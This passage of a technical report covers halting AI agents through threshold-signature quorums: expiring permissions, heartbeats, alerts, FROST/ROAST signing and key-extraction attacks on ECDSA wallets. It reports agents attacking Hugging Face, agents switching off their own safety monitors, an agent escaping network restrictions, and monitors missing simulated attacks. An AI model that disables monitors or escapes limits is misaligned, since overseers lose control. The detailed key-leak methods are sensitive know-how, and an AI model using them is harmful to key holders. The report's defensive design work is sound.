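| 2 | 0.098% | 1.6 seconds | 99.5% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 5 minutes | 0% |

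Requiring a second signer cuts the risk of a false halt fiftyfold, but the calculated loss of availability, which is almost zero, is an underestimate. When independent faults cause the loss of a quorum, exactly two signers usually remain, so both must agree to halt. Under the same assumptions, there is a 2% chance that an attacker controls either of them and can block the halt by refusing. A shared fault may leave only one signer. The second signer may also be a person who takes 20 minutes to wake up and read the message.

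The 4.9% figure covers only stolen keys. Mistakes by honest signers probably cause more false halts. If each of the five signers wrongly orders one halt a year, a one-signer rule produces five false halts a year, while a two-signer rule produces a false halt only when two signers make the same mistake at about the same time.

Expiring permissions allow a compromise in which one signer can order a halt that lasts slightly longer than a permission, say 12 minutes, and two signers can extend it. If the quorum is missing, the agent's last permission expires during the halt and nobody can renew it, so the agent stays stopped. If the quorum is available and disagrees with the halt, it keeps renewing the permission and the agent resumes when the halt ends. A thief with one key could repeat the order, so the verifier should accept only one unconfirmed halt from each signer until a quorum resets the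 count. Each halt order also needs a serial number, or an attacker could resend an old order.

The threshold can also depend on how much the order stops. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A reasonable rule for the company would let one signer halt one agent but require two to halt all of them. The verifier still has to receive the order, so the company relies on expiry if an attacker cuts the connection.

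### Resuming

Resuming an agent restores its authority, so it should require at least as many signers as granting a new permission. If one signer could resume the agent, a thief with one stolen key could undo every halt. In the 3-of-5 cluster, resuming takes three signers, and the agent stays stopped while fewer than three can sign.

Three signatures may not be enough to justify restarting an agent if the signers are under suspicion. If one signer halts the agent because it has found malware on three of the others, those three could approve the restart. The company should replace the cluster's key before restarting the agent, even though this prolongs the stoppage.

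Making agents easy to stop and hard to restart lets one hostile or overcautious signer cause long interruptions. Time-limited halts mostly solve this problem while the quorum is healthy. The problem remains during quorum loss, and its severity depends on whether stopping the agent leads to a safe state.

OpenAI has applied the same asymmetry to its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume, and some needed changes first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller case in which the company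 paused internal access to a model after seeing new kinds of failure. It restored limited access only after building new evaluations, adding monitoring and giving users more control.

Control Room also makes stopping easier than starting. ETV Bharat reports that a person or a monitoring system can tell it to stop a job, while The Insider reports that any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. These arrangements support the general practice of stopping quickly and restarting after review, but none of them sets a number of signers for each decision, so the company can't use them to choose between requiring two signers and three.

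### Alerts that carry no authority

Each signer can use its own ordinary key to sign alerts that report what it has observed, for example that it can't reach signers 2 and 4 or that the last renewal failed. The verifier should ignore all alerts. To prevent anyone from passing off a signed alert as an approval or a halt order, the signer can use a separate key for alerts or add a fixed label that marks the message's purpose. AuthGuard-R uses such a label for signed missions.

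A crashed signer can't report its own failure. The usual remedy is for each signer to send a short signed message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and for a missing heartbeat to raise the alarm. Each heartbeat needs a new number and a timestamp, or an attacker could replay old ones to hide an outage.

The monitoring program has to allow for lost messages. If five signers each send a heartbeat every minute and the network loses 1% of them at random, 72 go missing every day. If each one raised an alarm, people would soon start ignoring alarms. If the program waits until the same signer has missed three in a row, random losses cause two or three false alarms a year, and a real alarm comes about 3 minutes after a signer stops.

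Heartbeats can often warn people before the cluster loses its quorum. Under the 1% assumption, exactly two of the five signers are down for about 510 minutes a year, compared with 5 minutes for three or more. An alarm at two missing signers therefore gives staff a chance to repair one before a third fails, unless a shared cause takes out three at once.

A signer with a damaged key share may still send heartbeats, so the cluster should also sign something together at regular intervals. Permission renewals already provide this test. If permissions last 10 minutes and are renewed every 5, the first failed renewal always comes when the agent has about 5 minutes of authority left.

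The alarm must not depend on whatever has just failed. If the signers, the monitoring program and the staff chat all run in the same cloud, one outage can stop the cluster and keep staff from finding out. The company should run the monitoring program somewhere else and have it alert staff by another route, such as the telephone network. Staff also need to notice if the monitoring program stops. A daily test message helps, and so does a second program that checks for the first one's heartbeat.

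#### Forged and suppressed alerts

A thief with one signer's alert key can send false warnings, which waste time and may lead people to ignore real ones. If staff respond to an outage by switching on a single-signer fallback, a forged alert could also help the thief obtain authority, even though the verifier never reads alerts. Staff should check the state of the cluster directly before they change any rule.

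An attacker may also try to suppress an alert. Cutting off heartbeats raises the alarm, unless the attacker can change the program that listens for them. An agent with access to that program poses the same threat. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents switched off or removed safety monitoring during coding jobs in October 2026. The company should therefore deny the invoice agent access to the monitoring program, its settings and the keys that sign alerts.

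Quorum loss is much easier to detect than misconduct by an agent, because a missing signature is obvious, while a harmful payment may look ordinary. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. The attacks were designed to be hard to spot, so the results don't show how often monitors miss everyday faults. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research has found this reasoning to be an unreliable guide to the model's aims. These findings give the company a good reason not to rely on alerts alone while the agent still has valid permissions, since expiry works even if nobody notices a problem.

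### When nobody answers an alert

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a rule for alerts about dangerous behaviour by its models. Axios reported in September that an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI's statement has the same rule and adds a separate 30-minute target for issuing the alert after the monitoring system flags the activity. If both steps take the full time, the activity can continue for about an hour after it is flagged.

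The rule sensibly treats uncertainty as a reason to pause. But OpenAI's statement says that the teams are "expected to pause" the activity, so somebody still has to act, and the rule won't stop the activity if nobody reads the alert. Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases.

An incident on 20 September 2026 exposed this weakness. An agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system detected this about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes after that. Under the 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, unless they could show that the alert was false. The run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's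 *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which left people unsure whether they should stop it.

The alert worked and a person answered it quickly, yet the agent kept running. Acknowledging an alert should therefore not cancel the deadline; only a recorded decision to continue should. Mediafax also reports that OpenAI's monitoring rated some similar cases as less severe than they were. In others, the monitoring treated an agent's failure to obtain the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not got out, although its requests had reached outside services. For the invoice agent, an alert should state separately what the agent attempted, what reached the bank and what succeeded.

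The company could enforce the deadline automatically by having signers refuse to renew permissions once an alert has gone 30 minutes without a decision. The agent would then stop within 40 minutes of the alert. But this makes the alert a delayed halt order. Anyone who can forge an alert and keep staff from answering can stop the agent, so the company should apply the same threshold and limits to alerts as to other halts.

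An alert about quorum loss doesn't need this extra rule if permissions expire. If nobody answers the alert at night, the agent still loses its authority within 10 minutes, so it can't keep spending unsupervised for hours. The company may lose hours of work.

### What a halted agent does in the middle of a task

A halt may arrive after the agent has moved money between two accounts but before it has paid the supplier. The verifier can prevent some of these cases by refusing to let the agent start a task it may not have time to finish. If the transfer and the payment together take 4 minutes, the agent needs a permission with at least 4 minutes left, plus an allowance for clock error. This keeps the permission from expiring mid-task but doesn't protect the task from an urgent halt order. The permission must also specify whether such an order takes effect at once or after the current task.

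Other tasks have no convenient stopping point. A robot may be holding a heavy object when its permission expires. AuthGuard-R therefore separates progress on the mission from emergency safety. It refuses ordinary actions if a signature is invalid, a mission has expired, the robot's recorded state is out of date or the checking software fails. However, a small set of emergency actions may be approved in advance, such as stopping movement, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and requesting human help. A separate policy limits each of these actions to stated conditions. Chepuri and Srivastava also warn against letting the controller carry out the language model's raw instructions if the authorisation software crashes.

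One objection is that such a set lets attackers bypass the quorum by causing an outage or faking an emergency, then using the actions that need no new signatures.

In an early run of AuthGuard-R's tests, the robot's signed mission allowed it to return to base but omitted the intended condition that its battery be low, so the system accepted an improper return. After the researchers added the condition and replayed the same action, the system rejected it. The error was in the ordinary mission policy, and the tests did not cover the emergency set. The same mistake could easily occur there, since people may check an action less carefully when they think of it as safe.

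The wider results support checking rules strictly. In 240 attempts to mislead two language models, the models proposed 109 actions outside the signed mission, and AuthGuard-R rejected all of them. The tests used symbolic actions, without a physical robot or a full simulator, and the result depends on the policy stating the right conditions.

The objection is weakest for actions that give an attacker almost no extra power. An attacker who makes a robot stop or call for help can waste time but can't send it somewhere new. Returning to a safe position is riskier because the robot moves, perhaps through a crowded corridor. The quorum should fix the destination in advance, and a trusted sensor should confirm the emergency. A sign or message read by the language model isn't enough, because AuthGuard-R's list of attacks includes false emergency instructions to stop or return to base. The verifier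 should also limit how often the return action can be used, so that an attacker can't keep sending the robot back to base.

For the invoice agent, a suitable set would let it cancel unsent requests, save a record of unfinished work and call a member of staff. The set should not include refunds to an account that the agent chooses, because an attacker could use them to steal money. A trading agent that has bought only half of a hedged position is a harder case. Selling that half may reduce the danger, but an attacker could cause an outage to force the sale at a bad price. The quorum could set a price limit and a maximum amount in advance, though some risk would remain.

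A pre-approved set is still much narrower than a single-signer fallback, which lets one key authorise any action that the quorum could. The set's approval has to outlast any likely outage, so it can't expire after 10 minutes like an ordinary permission. The company should review and renew the set every few months while the quorum can sign, and send an alert whenever the agent uses it.

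## How signing protocols cope with missing signers

A 3-of-5 cluster still has a quorum when two of its signers fail, but whether it keeps signing depends on the protocol. Some protocols fix the group of signers at the start of each attempt, so the attempt fails if one of them drops out, even when enough healthy signers remain. The company can handle this without lowering the threshold by retrying with a group of healthy signers and replacing lost shares before too few remain to sign.

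### How FROST builds a signature

FROST, the two-round protocol that Connolly and colleagues specified, fixes the group in this way. The IETF, the internet standards body, hosts the specification as RFC 9591. Suppose the coordinator chooses signers 1, 2 and 3 to sign m, the 40,000-euro payment request. Each signer i holds its share s_i of the key s. Everyone knows the cluster's public key P and each signer's public share, P_i = s_i·B.

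In the first round, each signer picks two secret random numbers, d_i and e_i, and sends the coordinator the commitments D_i = d_i·B and E_i = e_i·B. The commitments fix the two numbers without revealing them. Because the commitments don't depend on the message, a signer can prepare them in advance.

In the second round, the coordinator sends the three signers the request and the list of all their commitments. Each signer checks the request, makes sure its own commitments are on the list, and works out four public values:

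- ρ_i, the binding factor, is a hash of the public key, the request, the whole list and the signer's number.
- R is the sum of D_j + ρ_j·E_j over the three signers.
- c = H(R, P, m) is the same hash as in an ordinary Schnorr signature.
- λ_i is the multiplier from secret sharing, which depends on who else is in the group.

The signer then sends its contribution,

z_i = d_i + e_i·ρ_i + λ_i·s_i·c,

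and deletes d_i and e_i. The coordinator adds the contributions to get z. The random parts d_i + e_i·ρ_i add up to the number r that lies behind R, and the terms λ_i·s_i add up to s. So z = r + c·s, and (R, z) is an ordinary Schnorr signature.

In the earlier toy example, the shares of signers 1, 2 and 3 are 15, 16 and 10, and their multipliers are 3, −3 and 1. If c is 6 and the random parts are 14, 11 and 14, the contributions leave remainders of 12, 12 and 6 when divided by 17. These add up to 30, which leaves a remainder of 13. The formula r + c·s gives 5 + 6·7 = 47, which also leaves 13.

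### Why one silent signer ends the session

Suppose signer 3 sends its commitments and then loses its connection. Signers 4 and 5 are healthy, but neither can take its place, because R includes signer 3's commitments and c depends on R. The multipliers also depend on the group. In the toy example, replacing signer 3 with signer 4 changes signer 1's multiplier from 3 to 14 and signer 2's from 14 (the same as −3) to 15. No other group can use the contributions that signers 1 and 2 have already sent, so the coordinator has to start again with new commitments.

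A bad contribution has the same effect as a missing one. If the finished signature fails verification, the coordinator can test each contribution by checking whether z_i·B = D_i + ρ_i·E_i + c·λ_i·P_i. This identifies the signer that sent the bad contribution, but nobody else can calculate the correct value, because that requires signer 3's share.

Inviting spare signers makes a session more likely to fail. The coordinator may choose more than three signers, but all of them must then finish. If each signer has a 1% chance of dropping out during a session, a session of three fails 3.0% of the time and a session of five fails 4.9% of the time. Both figures are far higher than the cluster's chance of losing its quorum, so a good retry method is very important.

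The specification suggests excluding misbehaving signers when retrying. To exclude a silent signer, the coordinator needs a time limit. A short limit excludes honest signers on slow connections, and a long one delays payments whenever a signer is offline. The coordinator could instead start a session for every possible signing group at once. A 3-of-5 cluster has 10 such groups, but an 11-of-15 cluster has 1,365, as Ruffing pointed out in *ROAST*, a 2022 conference talk. A 67-of-100 cluster has about 3 × 10²⁶.

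Some other schemes avoid the problem. *ROAST in Rust* (Schacher, 2024) explains that threshold versions of BLS and RSA need only one round. Each signer signs independently, and any t valid partial signatures combine into a full one. If signer 3 disappears, the coordinator uses signer 4's partial signature instead. But the verifier must accept BLS or RSA signatures. A company that controls its own verifier may well prefer one of these schemes, while one that needs Schnorr signatures has to make FROST tolerate dropouts.

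### Regrouping with ROAST

Guaranteed output, which cryptographers usually call robustness, means that t honest signers who want to sign will eventually get a signature, whatever the other n − t do. ROAST is a procedure for running FROST that adds this guarantee. In *ROAST*, an announcement from the company Blockstream, Ruffing, Jin and Nick say they wanted it for Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin. At the time, 11 of Liquid's 15 operators had to sign before it released any bitcoin, and their software needed to sign automatically.

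The coordinator keeps a list of available signers, which a signer joins by sending commitments. As soon as the list holds t signers, the coordinator removes them and starts a FROST session with them. A signer that answers with a valid contribution includes new commitments in the same message and goes back on the list. A signer that stays silent remains off the list, and the coordinator permanently ignores any signer that sends an invalid contribution. The coordinator never cancels a session and needs no time limit.

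Here is the worst case for the 3-of-5 cluster, in which signers 4 and 5 send commitments but never contribute.

| What happens | Available signers afterwards | Sessions started |
|---|---|---|
| Signers 1, 3 and 4 send commitments | none | A, with 1, 3 and 4 |
| Signers 2 and 5 send commitments | 2 and 5 | none |
| Signer 1 contributes to A | none | B, with 1, 2 and 5 |
| Signer 3 contributes to A | 3 | none |
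| Signers 1 and 2 contribute to B | none | C, with 1, 2 and 3 |
| Signers 1, 2 and 3 contribute to C | 1, 2 and 3 | none, because C yields a signature |

Signer 4 holds up session A and signer 5 holds up session B. Neither can hold up a second session, because the coordinator doesn't put a signer into a new session until it has answered in its previous one. In general, n − t faulty signers can block at most n − t sessions, so the coordinator needs at most n − t + 1. The coordinator can always start the next session, because the t honest signers eventually answer and become available again.

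If signer 4 was only slow and eventually answers, session A also finishes, and the company has two valid signatures on the same request. The second signature does no harm if the verifier rejects a serial number it has already seen. ROAST also relies on FROST remaining secure when a signer takes part in several sessions. In some other protocols, attackers can steal keys if signing continues after an abort.

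The procedure can also work around signers that refuse. If signers 4 and 5 reject the invoice and the other three approve it, the coordinator will find those three. If a third signer refuses or fails, only two signers ever return to the list and no further session starts.

A faulty coordinator can't forge a signature, but it can stall signing. Ruffing proposes that n − t + 1 signers each run the procedure as coordinator, so that at least one of them is honest. A 3-of-5 cluster would then need three coordinators and about three times as many messages.

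### Timings with faulty signers

The developers tested an unoptimised Python version, with the coordinator in San Francisco and all the signers on one server in Frankfurt. The round trip took 153 milliseconds. They tried an 11-of-15 cluster with four faulty signers and a 67-of-100 cluster with 33. Ruffing reported that when the faulty signers crashed after the first round without coordinating, the smaller cluster signed in under a second and the larger one in 0.7 seconds. When the faulty signers worked together to spoil as many sessions as possible, signing took about 1 second in the smaller cluster and 7 seconds in the larger one.

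Schacher reports 6.428 seconds for the slowest case. With 33 faulty signers working together, ROAST may need 34 sessions, or about 0.19 seconds per session, which is slightly more than one round trip. At that rate, a 3-of-5 cluster spread over the same distance would take around 0.6 seconds in the worst case.

Schacher wrote a separate version in Rust for his master's thesis at the University of Bern and ran each signer on its own virtual machine. The faulty signers behaved honestly for a set number of rounds and then fell silent. These are the average times when the cluster received one request per second:

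| Location of signers | Rule | Faulty signers | Time without faults | Time with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region | 5-of-7 | 2 | 62 ms | 96 ms |
| One region | 85-of-127 | 42 | 96 ms | 445 ms |
| Worldwide | 5-of-7 | 2 | 360 ms | 762 ms |
| Worldwide | 85-of-127 | 42 | 484 ms | 530 ms |

The worldwide 5-of-7 results are oddly slow, and Schacher could not explain them. His faulty signers were also less disruptive than they might have been. With 42 of them, ROAST could have needed 43 sessions, but it averaged about two and never needed more than six. In the largest cluster's worldwide test with faults, only 86% of the signing runs across its machines finished, because some machines ran out of processing power and crashed.

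All these tests kept the number of faulty signers below a third of the cluster. Schacher writes that ROAST guarantees a result only below that limit, but the proof he summarises needs only t honest signers and a working coordinator. Ruffing and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to a 7-of-13 group with six disruptive members. The proof therefore implies that the 3-of-5 cluster with two faulty signers should be safe, although these tests did not cover that case.

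Newer benchmarks measure speed more than recovery. *Thetacrypt* (2025), which describes the Bern group's software for threshold cryptography, tested FROST and other schemes on 7, 31 and 127 machines, both in one data centre and across four. It varied the location, cluster size, request rate and message size, but not the number of faulty machines. Near One's *benchmarking models* (2026) compares schemes that tolerate the same number of malicious parties, because such schemes may need different numbers of active participants. This matters to a company choosing a protocol, since a scheme that protects the key from two malicious parties may need more than three signers online.

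None of the ROAST tests produced a signature from fewer than t signers. In the 67-of-100 test, exactly 67 signers stayed healthy, so losing one more would have stopped signing. The results show that a cluster can use its spare signers quickly, but give no evidence about how to operate after losing quorum.

The signers in these tests were also programs that approved every request. For the invoice agent, checking the order and the payee may take longer than signing, and a human approver may take an hour. ROAST can handle these delays because it has no time limit, but its test timings apply only to clusters in which every signer is a machine.

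### Blaming the wrong signer

Identifiable abort means that when a session fails, the protocol identifies at least one signer that caused the failure. FROST with a coordinator provides this for bad contributions, and ROAST depends on it to decide which signers to ignore. A protocol can have identifiable abort without guaranteed output. Operators then know which signers to remove but have to start the next session themselves.

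Some developers leave out the coordinator and have the signers send everything directly to one another. *Threshold Cryptography II*, a post by the blockchain security company CertiK, explains how this can lead to false accusations. In its example, signer 1 is malicious and signers 2, 3 and 4 are honest. Signer 1 sends one pair of commitments to signers 2 and 3 and a different pair to signer 4. Signer 4 then calculates its contribution from a different list of commitments than signers 2 and 3 have, so it fails their check. Signer 1 escapes blame by sending each of them a contribution that matches the commitments they received.

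This is dangerous if the cluster automatically removes any signer that gets blamed. Normally, an attacker has to control three signers to block a 3-of-5 cluster. With automatic removal, one malicious signer could get two honest ones expelled. Only three signers would then remain, and the malicious one could block every payment by refusing to sign.

CertiK recommends an extra round in which the signers compare the commitments they received and abort if any differ. If at least two signers are honest, this prevents the false accusation, but it doesn't necessarily identify the culprit. If each signer also signs its commitments together with a session number, two conflicting versions prove who sent them. An honest coordinator avoids the problem by sending everyone the same list.

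Operators should look for the cause before they remove a signer. A software bug may make a signer fail a check, and a lost connection may stop it from responding.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4*, address the more serious accusation that an honest signer helped to forge a signature. They add a check to FROST2, a faster variant of FROST, to confirm that each signer's commitments came from that signer. They prove that, under standard assumptions, an attacker who chooses in advance which signers to corrupt cannot frame an honest signer in this way. Even with this check, the new version is 64–79% faster than FROST when signers prepare their commitments beforehand.

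### Repairing and replacing shares

Regrouping works around missing signers but doesn't bring them back. If a fire destroys signer 5's share, the company has to restore that share or issue new ones.

Share repair gives a replacement machine the same share that signer 5 had. Any three shares determine the polynomial, including its value at 5, which is signer 5's original share. In the toy example, signers 1, 2 and 3 can calculate it as 3·15 − 8·16 + 6·10 = −23, which is 11 modulo 17.

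Three signers can rebuild signer 5's share on a new machine without revealing their own shares. Each calculates its own term of the sum that equals signer 5's share, then splits that term into three random pieces that add up to it. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two. Each then adds up the three pieces it holds and sends the total to the new signer 5, which adds the three totals to get its share. If somebody stole the old machine, the thief's copy of the share still works, because it is identical to the new one.

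Resharing solves this by changing all the shares. Each of three old signers picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is λ_i·s_i, its own share times its multiplier. It sends each new signer the polynomial's value at that signer's number, and the new signer adds the values it receives to get its new share. The sum of the three polynomials still has the value s at zero, so the private and public keys stay the same, but the sum is otherwise random. The company can change n and t at the same time.

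A dishonest signer could ruin the new shares by sending inconsistent values. Schacher describes a standard defence, Feldman's verifiable secret sharing, in which the sender publishes commitments to its polynomial so that each recipient can check the value it received. The old signers should keep their shares until the new cluster has produced a test signature.

After that, the signers must erase their old shares. Suppose resharing replaces the toy polynomial with 7 + 4x + 2x². The new shares are 13, 6, 3, 4 and 9. A thief who combines signer 1's old share with the new shares of signers 2 and 3 gets 13 instead of the secret, 7. Three old shares, however, still give 7, and the verifier accepts signatures made with them because the public key hasn't changed. At least three of the five old shares must therefore be erased, including every backup. Even if the company reshares from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7,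 anyone with three old shares can still sign. If a thief already holds three, the company needs a new public key.

Both repair and resharing need at least three surviving shares, because two shares reveal nothing about the key. The company should therefore repair or reshare as soon as one share is permanently lost.

### Restoring a signer from a backup

Restoring a signer from a backup can expose its share if the signer reuses the one-time values d_i and e_i, which it stores between the two rounds. Suppose the company backs up signer 1 after the signer has sent its commitments. The signer then contributes to a session and deletes the values. If the machine fails and the company restores the backup, the values return, and the signer may use them again.

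In an ordinary Schnorr signature, two uses of the same random number r are enough to reveal the key. An observer subtracts z′ = r + c′·s from z = r + c·s, which leaves z − z′ = (c − c′)·s, and divides by c − c′. FROST has two random numbers, so the calculation takes three uses. Writing a for the public product λ_i·c in each session, the observer has

z = d + e·ρ + s_i·a

z′ = d + e·ρ′ + s_i·a′

z″ = d + e·ρ″ + s_i·a″.

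The only unknowns are d, e and s_i. Subtracting the second and third equations from the first removes d:

z − z′ = e·(ρ − ρ′) + s_i·(a − a′)

z − z″ = e·(ρ − ρ″) + s_i·(a − a″).

Multiplying the first of these by (ρ − ρ″) and the second by (ρ − ρ′), then subtracting, removes e and leaves one equation for the share s_i. The observer needs only the requests, commitments and contributions, all of which FROST allows signers to send over a public channel.

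The IETF's text forbids even a second use. Two uses still leave one unknown too many for this method to work, but the safety margin is poor because a company that restores a backup once may well restore it again. One revealed share doesn't give away the key of a 3-of-5 cluster, but if the company restores all five signers from the same set of backups, the same mistake can reveal three shares at once.

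The backup should contain the key share but no one-time values. A restored signer should discard any it finds, then send new commitments before it signs anything. This matters particularly with ROAST, because a signer always has unused values in storage while it waits for its next session. The coordinator can help by recording used commitments and rejecting repeats.

Restoring a signer from a backup can make it reuse one-time values, even if its random numbers are good. In an earlier draft of the specification, *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (Connolly, 2023), each signer calculates each one-time value from its key share and 32 new random bytes. This keeps the chance of an accidental repeat below 1 in 2¹²⁸ for up to 2⁶⁴ signatures, but it doesn't prevent a backup from bringing back old values. Restoring a snapshot of a whole virtual machine can also return its random number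 generator to an earlier state, and the generator may then produce the same bytes again. The company should give the generator new input before a restored signer rejoins.

Arctic, a more recent protocol that Schacher describes, avoids storing these values. Signers calculate them from the session's data and do so again in the second round, so restoring a backup cannot bring back old ones. However, Arctic needs more signers online. A version that tolerates misbehaving signers requires at least 3t − 2 participants, or seven when t is 3, but the company's cluster has only five.

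## When a failed signing attempt must not be retried

ROAST can keep regrouping signers because an attacker learns nothing new from a failed FROST session. The coordinator checks each contribution against public values, so a dishonest signer could work out the result in advance. In some protocols for ECDSA, the signature scheme used for Ethereum payments, whether signing fails can depend on an honest signer's secret. A dishonest signer can then send a bad contribution, see whether signing fails and learn part of that secret. If the cluster keeps retrying, the attacker may eventually learn its key.

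### One bit per attempt

*Fast Secure Two-Party ECDSA Signing* (Lindell, 2017) introduced a 2-of-2 protocol that developers call Lindell17. For example, a customer's phone might hold one share of a key and a wallet company's server the other. The phone also has a copy of the server's share under Paillier encryption, which lets it calculate with the share without being able to read it. To sign a payment, the phone uses this copy to compute an encrypted, partly finished signature. The server decrypts it, finishes it and checks the result against the public key.

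Earlier protocols made each party prove that its encrypted messages were correctly formed. Lindell left these slow proofs out of signing, because a malformed message produces an invalid signature, which the server detects. Signing took about 37 milliseconds, roughly a hundred times faster than the previous best method. Without the proofs, the server must stop signing after an invalid signature. Lindell showed that sessions can also run in parallel, but only if an abort in one session stops all of them.

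The attack exploits the fact that Paillier encryption works modulo a large number N, while ECDSA works modulo a different number, q. An attacker who controls the phone can craft a message that halves the server's share modulo N.

In a toy example, N is 77 and q is 17. If the server's share is 6, half of it is 3 modulo both numbers, and the signature is valid. If the share is 7, half of it modulo 77 is 42, because 2·42 = 77 + 7. But 42 is 8 modulo 17, and the correct half modulo 17 is 12, so the signature fails. The attacker can therefore infer that the share is even if the signature is valid and odd if it isn't. The attacker then divides by 4, 8 and so on, correcting for the bits already known, and learns one more bit each time.

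A real share has 256 bits, so the attack takes 256 attempts, about half of which fail if the bits are random. Fireblocks, the custody company whose researchers found the attack, estimates that roughly 200 attempts are enough if the attacker guesses the remaining bits by brute force.

The attacker gains two bits per failure on average, so a server that locks after its tenth failure leaks about 20 bits. Finding the rest would still take around 2¹¹⁸ steps, which is infeasible. A hundred failures would leak about 200 bits. A small lifetime limit on failures would therefore protect against this attack, but a limit that resets every day would not. Lindell's rule of stopping at the first failure is safer because another attack might gain more from each failure.

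### Keys taken from live wallets

In *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2024) tested the attack on a real service. They opened an account with the wallet company ZenGo, so that their device and ZenGo's server shared an Ethereum key. After 256 signatures they had the server's share, which they combined with their own to rebuild the whole key. They counted five affected vendors or code libraries and found no safe implementation of Lindell17.

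Fireblocks also confirmed the flaw in a Coinbase library that companies use to build wallets. Coinbase and ZenGo both fixed their code before Fireblocks published the attack in August 2023, and both told Fireblocks that nobody had exploited it. *CVE-2023-33242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes the flaw to wallets not following the proof's assumption about aborts after a failed signature.

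The vendors played down the danger. Zengo stressed that an attacker would need malware on the user's own device, and Coinbase told CoinDesk (2023) that the flaw was "nearly impossible to exploit" in its case because it required a malicious server. These may be fair estimates of how hard it is to take over one party, but splitting a key is meant to keep it safe even after one party is taken over.

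The party that finishes the signature is the one at risk. If that party is an automated server, the attacker can send 256 requests in less than 10 seconds, at 37 milliseconds each. If it is a customer's phone, the customer may have to approve each payment, which slows the attack. Fireblocks warns that customers may still blame the failures on an unreliable app and try again.

An AI agent that automatically resubmits failed requests would help the attacker in the same way. None of these tests involved agents, but the leak depends on the signing protocol, not on who requests the signature. The result therefore applies to an agent's cluster that uses Lindell17 and ignores failures, but not to one that uses FROST.

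Refusing to continue after a failure doesn't stop every attack. The same researchers took a key share from a live server at BitGo, another custody company, using a single signature. Another attack, on a widely used family of protocols called GG18/20, needs 16 signatures. Both attacks can run without producing a failed signature, so the signers would have no reason to stop.

### Locked funds or a leaked key

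Fireblocks describes a dilemma for developers. If a wallet stops signing after a failed attempt, its owner may lose access to the funds, but if it continues, each attempt may reveal more of the key. Stopping is especially serious on a public ledger, because moving the money to a new key requires a signature from the old one.

Makriyannis and colleagues consider a strict halt somewhat unrealistic. Developers may implement it incorrectly, and operators may struggle to tell an attack from a software bug. Anyone able to flip one bit in the phone's message could also lock the wallet indefinitely. They recommend adding the proofs Lindell left out.

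Fireblocks sells custody in competition with the companies it tested. Its *Vulnerabilities discovered and patched in legacy MPC algorithm* contrasts an older protocol with Fireblocks' own, which it promotes as faster and as having the necessary proofs. The attack is well supported, since the researchers published working code and the vendors changed their own code in response. The advice to prefer proofs over halting deserves a little more caution, although the technical argument for it is sound.

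### The same leak without Paillier encryption

Some ECDSA protocols replace Paillier encryption with oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of several values from a sender without learning the others or revealing which one it chose. Because these transfers are slow, each pair of signers runs only a few, during setup, and then uses faster operations to expand them into the many that signing requires. The pair reuses this setup for every signature.

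Trail of Bits' *Don't overextend your Oblivious Transfer* describes how this reuse can expose a key. During the expansion, one signer checks that the other has followed the rules, but the check depends on secret bits that the checking signer chose at setup. In a selective-abort attack, a dishonest signer can tamper with the data at chosen places and learn some of those bits from whether the checking signer aborts. The protocols are designed so that a single run reveals too little to matter, but over many runs with the same setup, the attacker can learn every bit and eventually recover the signing key.

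Trail of Bits, a security company, found this flaw in the software of a client it could not yet name. The company's remedy is to exclude the cheating signer and discard the setup shared with it. Most of the public libraries Trail of Bits examined gave only a vague error such as "correlation check failed". Only one warned that the failure might be an attack and that users should not rerun the protocol.

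A later audit, Trail of Bits' *Silence Laboratories Silent Shard Security Assessment* (2024), shows why the wording of an error matters. It examined a library for DKLs23, a protocol based on oblivious transfer. The DKLs23 paper requires a signer that detects a failed check to abort the session, abort any other session it is running with the same party, and never sign with that party again. The library instead crashed without identifying the party responsible.

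Its users could then either keep signing with an attacker they couldn't identify or ban everyone in the session. Banning everyone might leave too few signers to reach the threshold, making the key useless. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned reviewing one of the first DKLs23 libraries* (2025), Silence Laboratories fixed the problem with an error that names the party to ban. The auditors found this flaw by reviewing code, so it is weaker evidence than the key taken from ZenGo's server, but the mistake is the same.

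### Deciding whether to retry

Fireblocks advises operators to record invalid signatures separately from time-outs, since an invalid signature should appear only during an attack or because of a serious bug. For the company's 3-of-5 cluster, a workable policy separates three cases:

| What happened | What the signers do | When signing can continue |
|---|---|---|
| A signer timed out before anyone sent data that depends on a long-term secret | Close the session | At once, with new one-time values and any three signers |
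| A check traced a bad contribution to one signer | End all sessions with that signer and discard any setup shared with it | At once, if three other signers remain |
| The signature is invalid and nobody can explain why | Stop every session that uses the key | After the company finds the cause and replaces any secrets that may have leaked |

A crash can hide a failed check, so it matters when a time-out happens. When Silent Shard crashed, a coordinator might have seen only that a signer had stopped answering. With a protocol of this kind, the company should treat a late time-out as unexplained until it finds a harmless cause, such as a power cut, in the signer's own log. With FROST, the coordinator can retry after a time-out at any stage.

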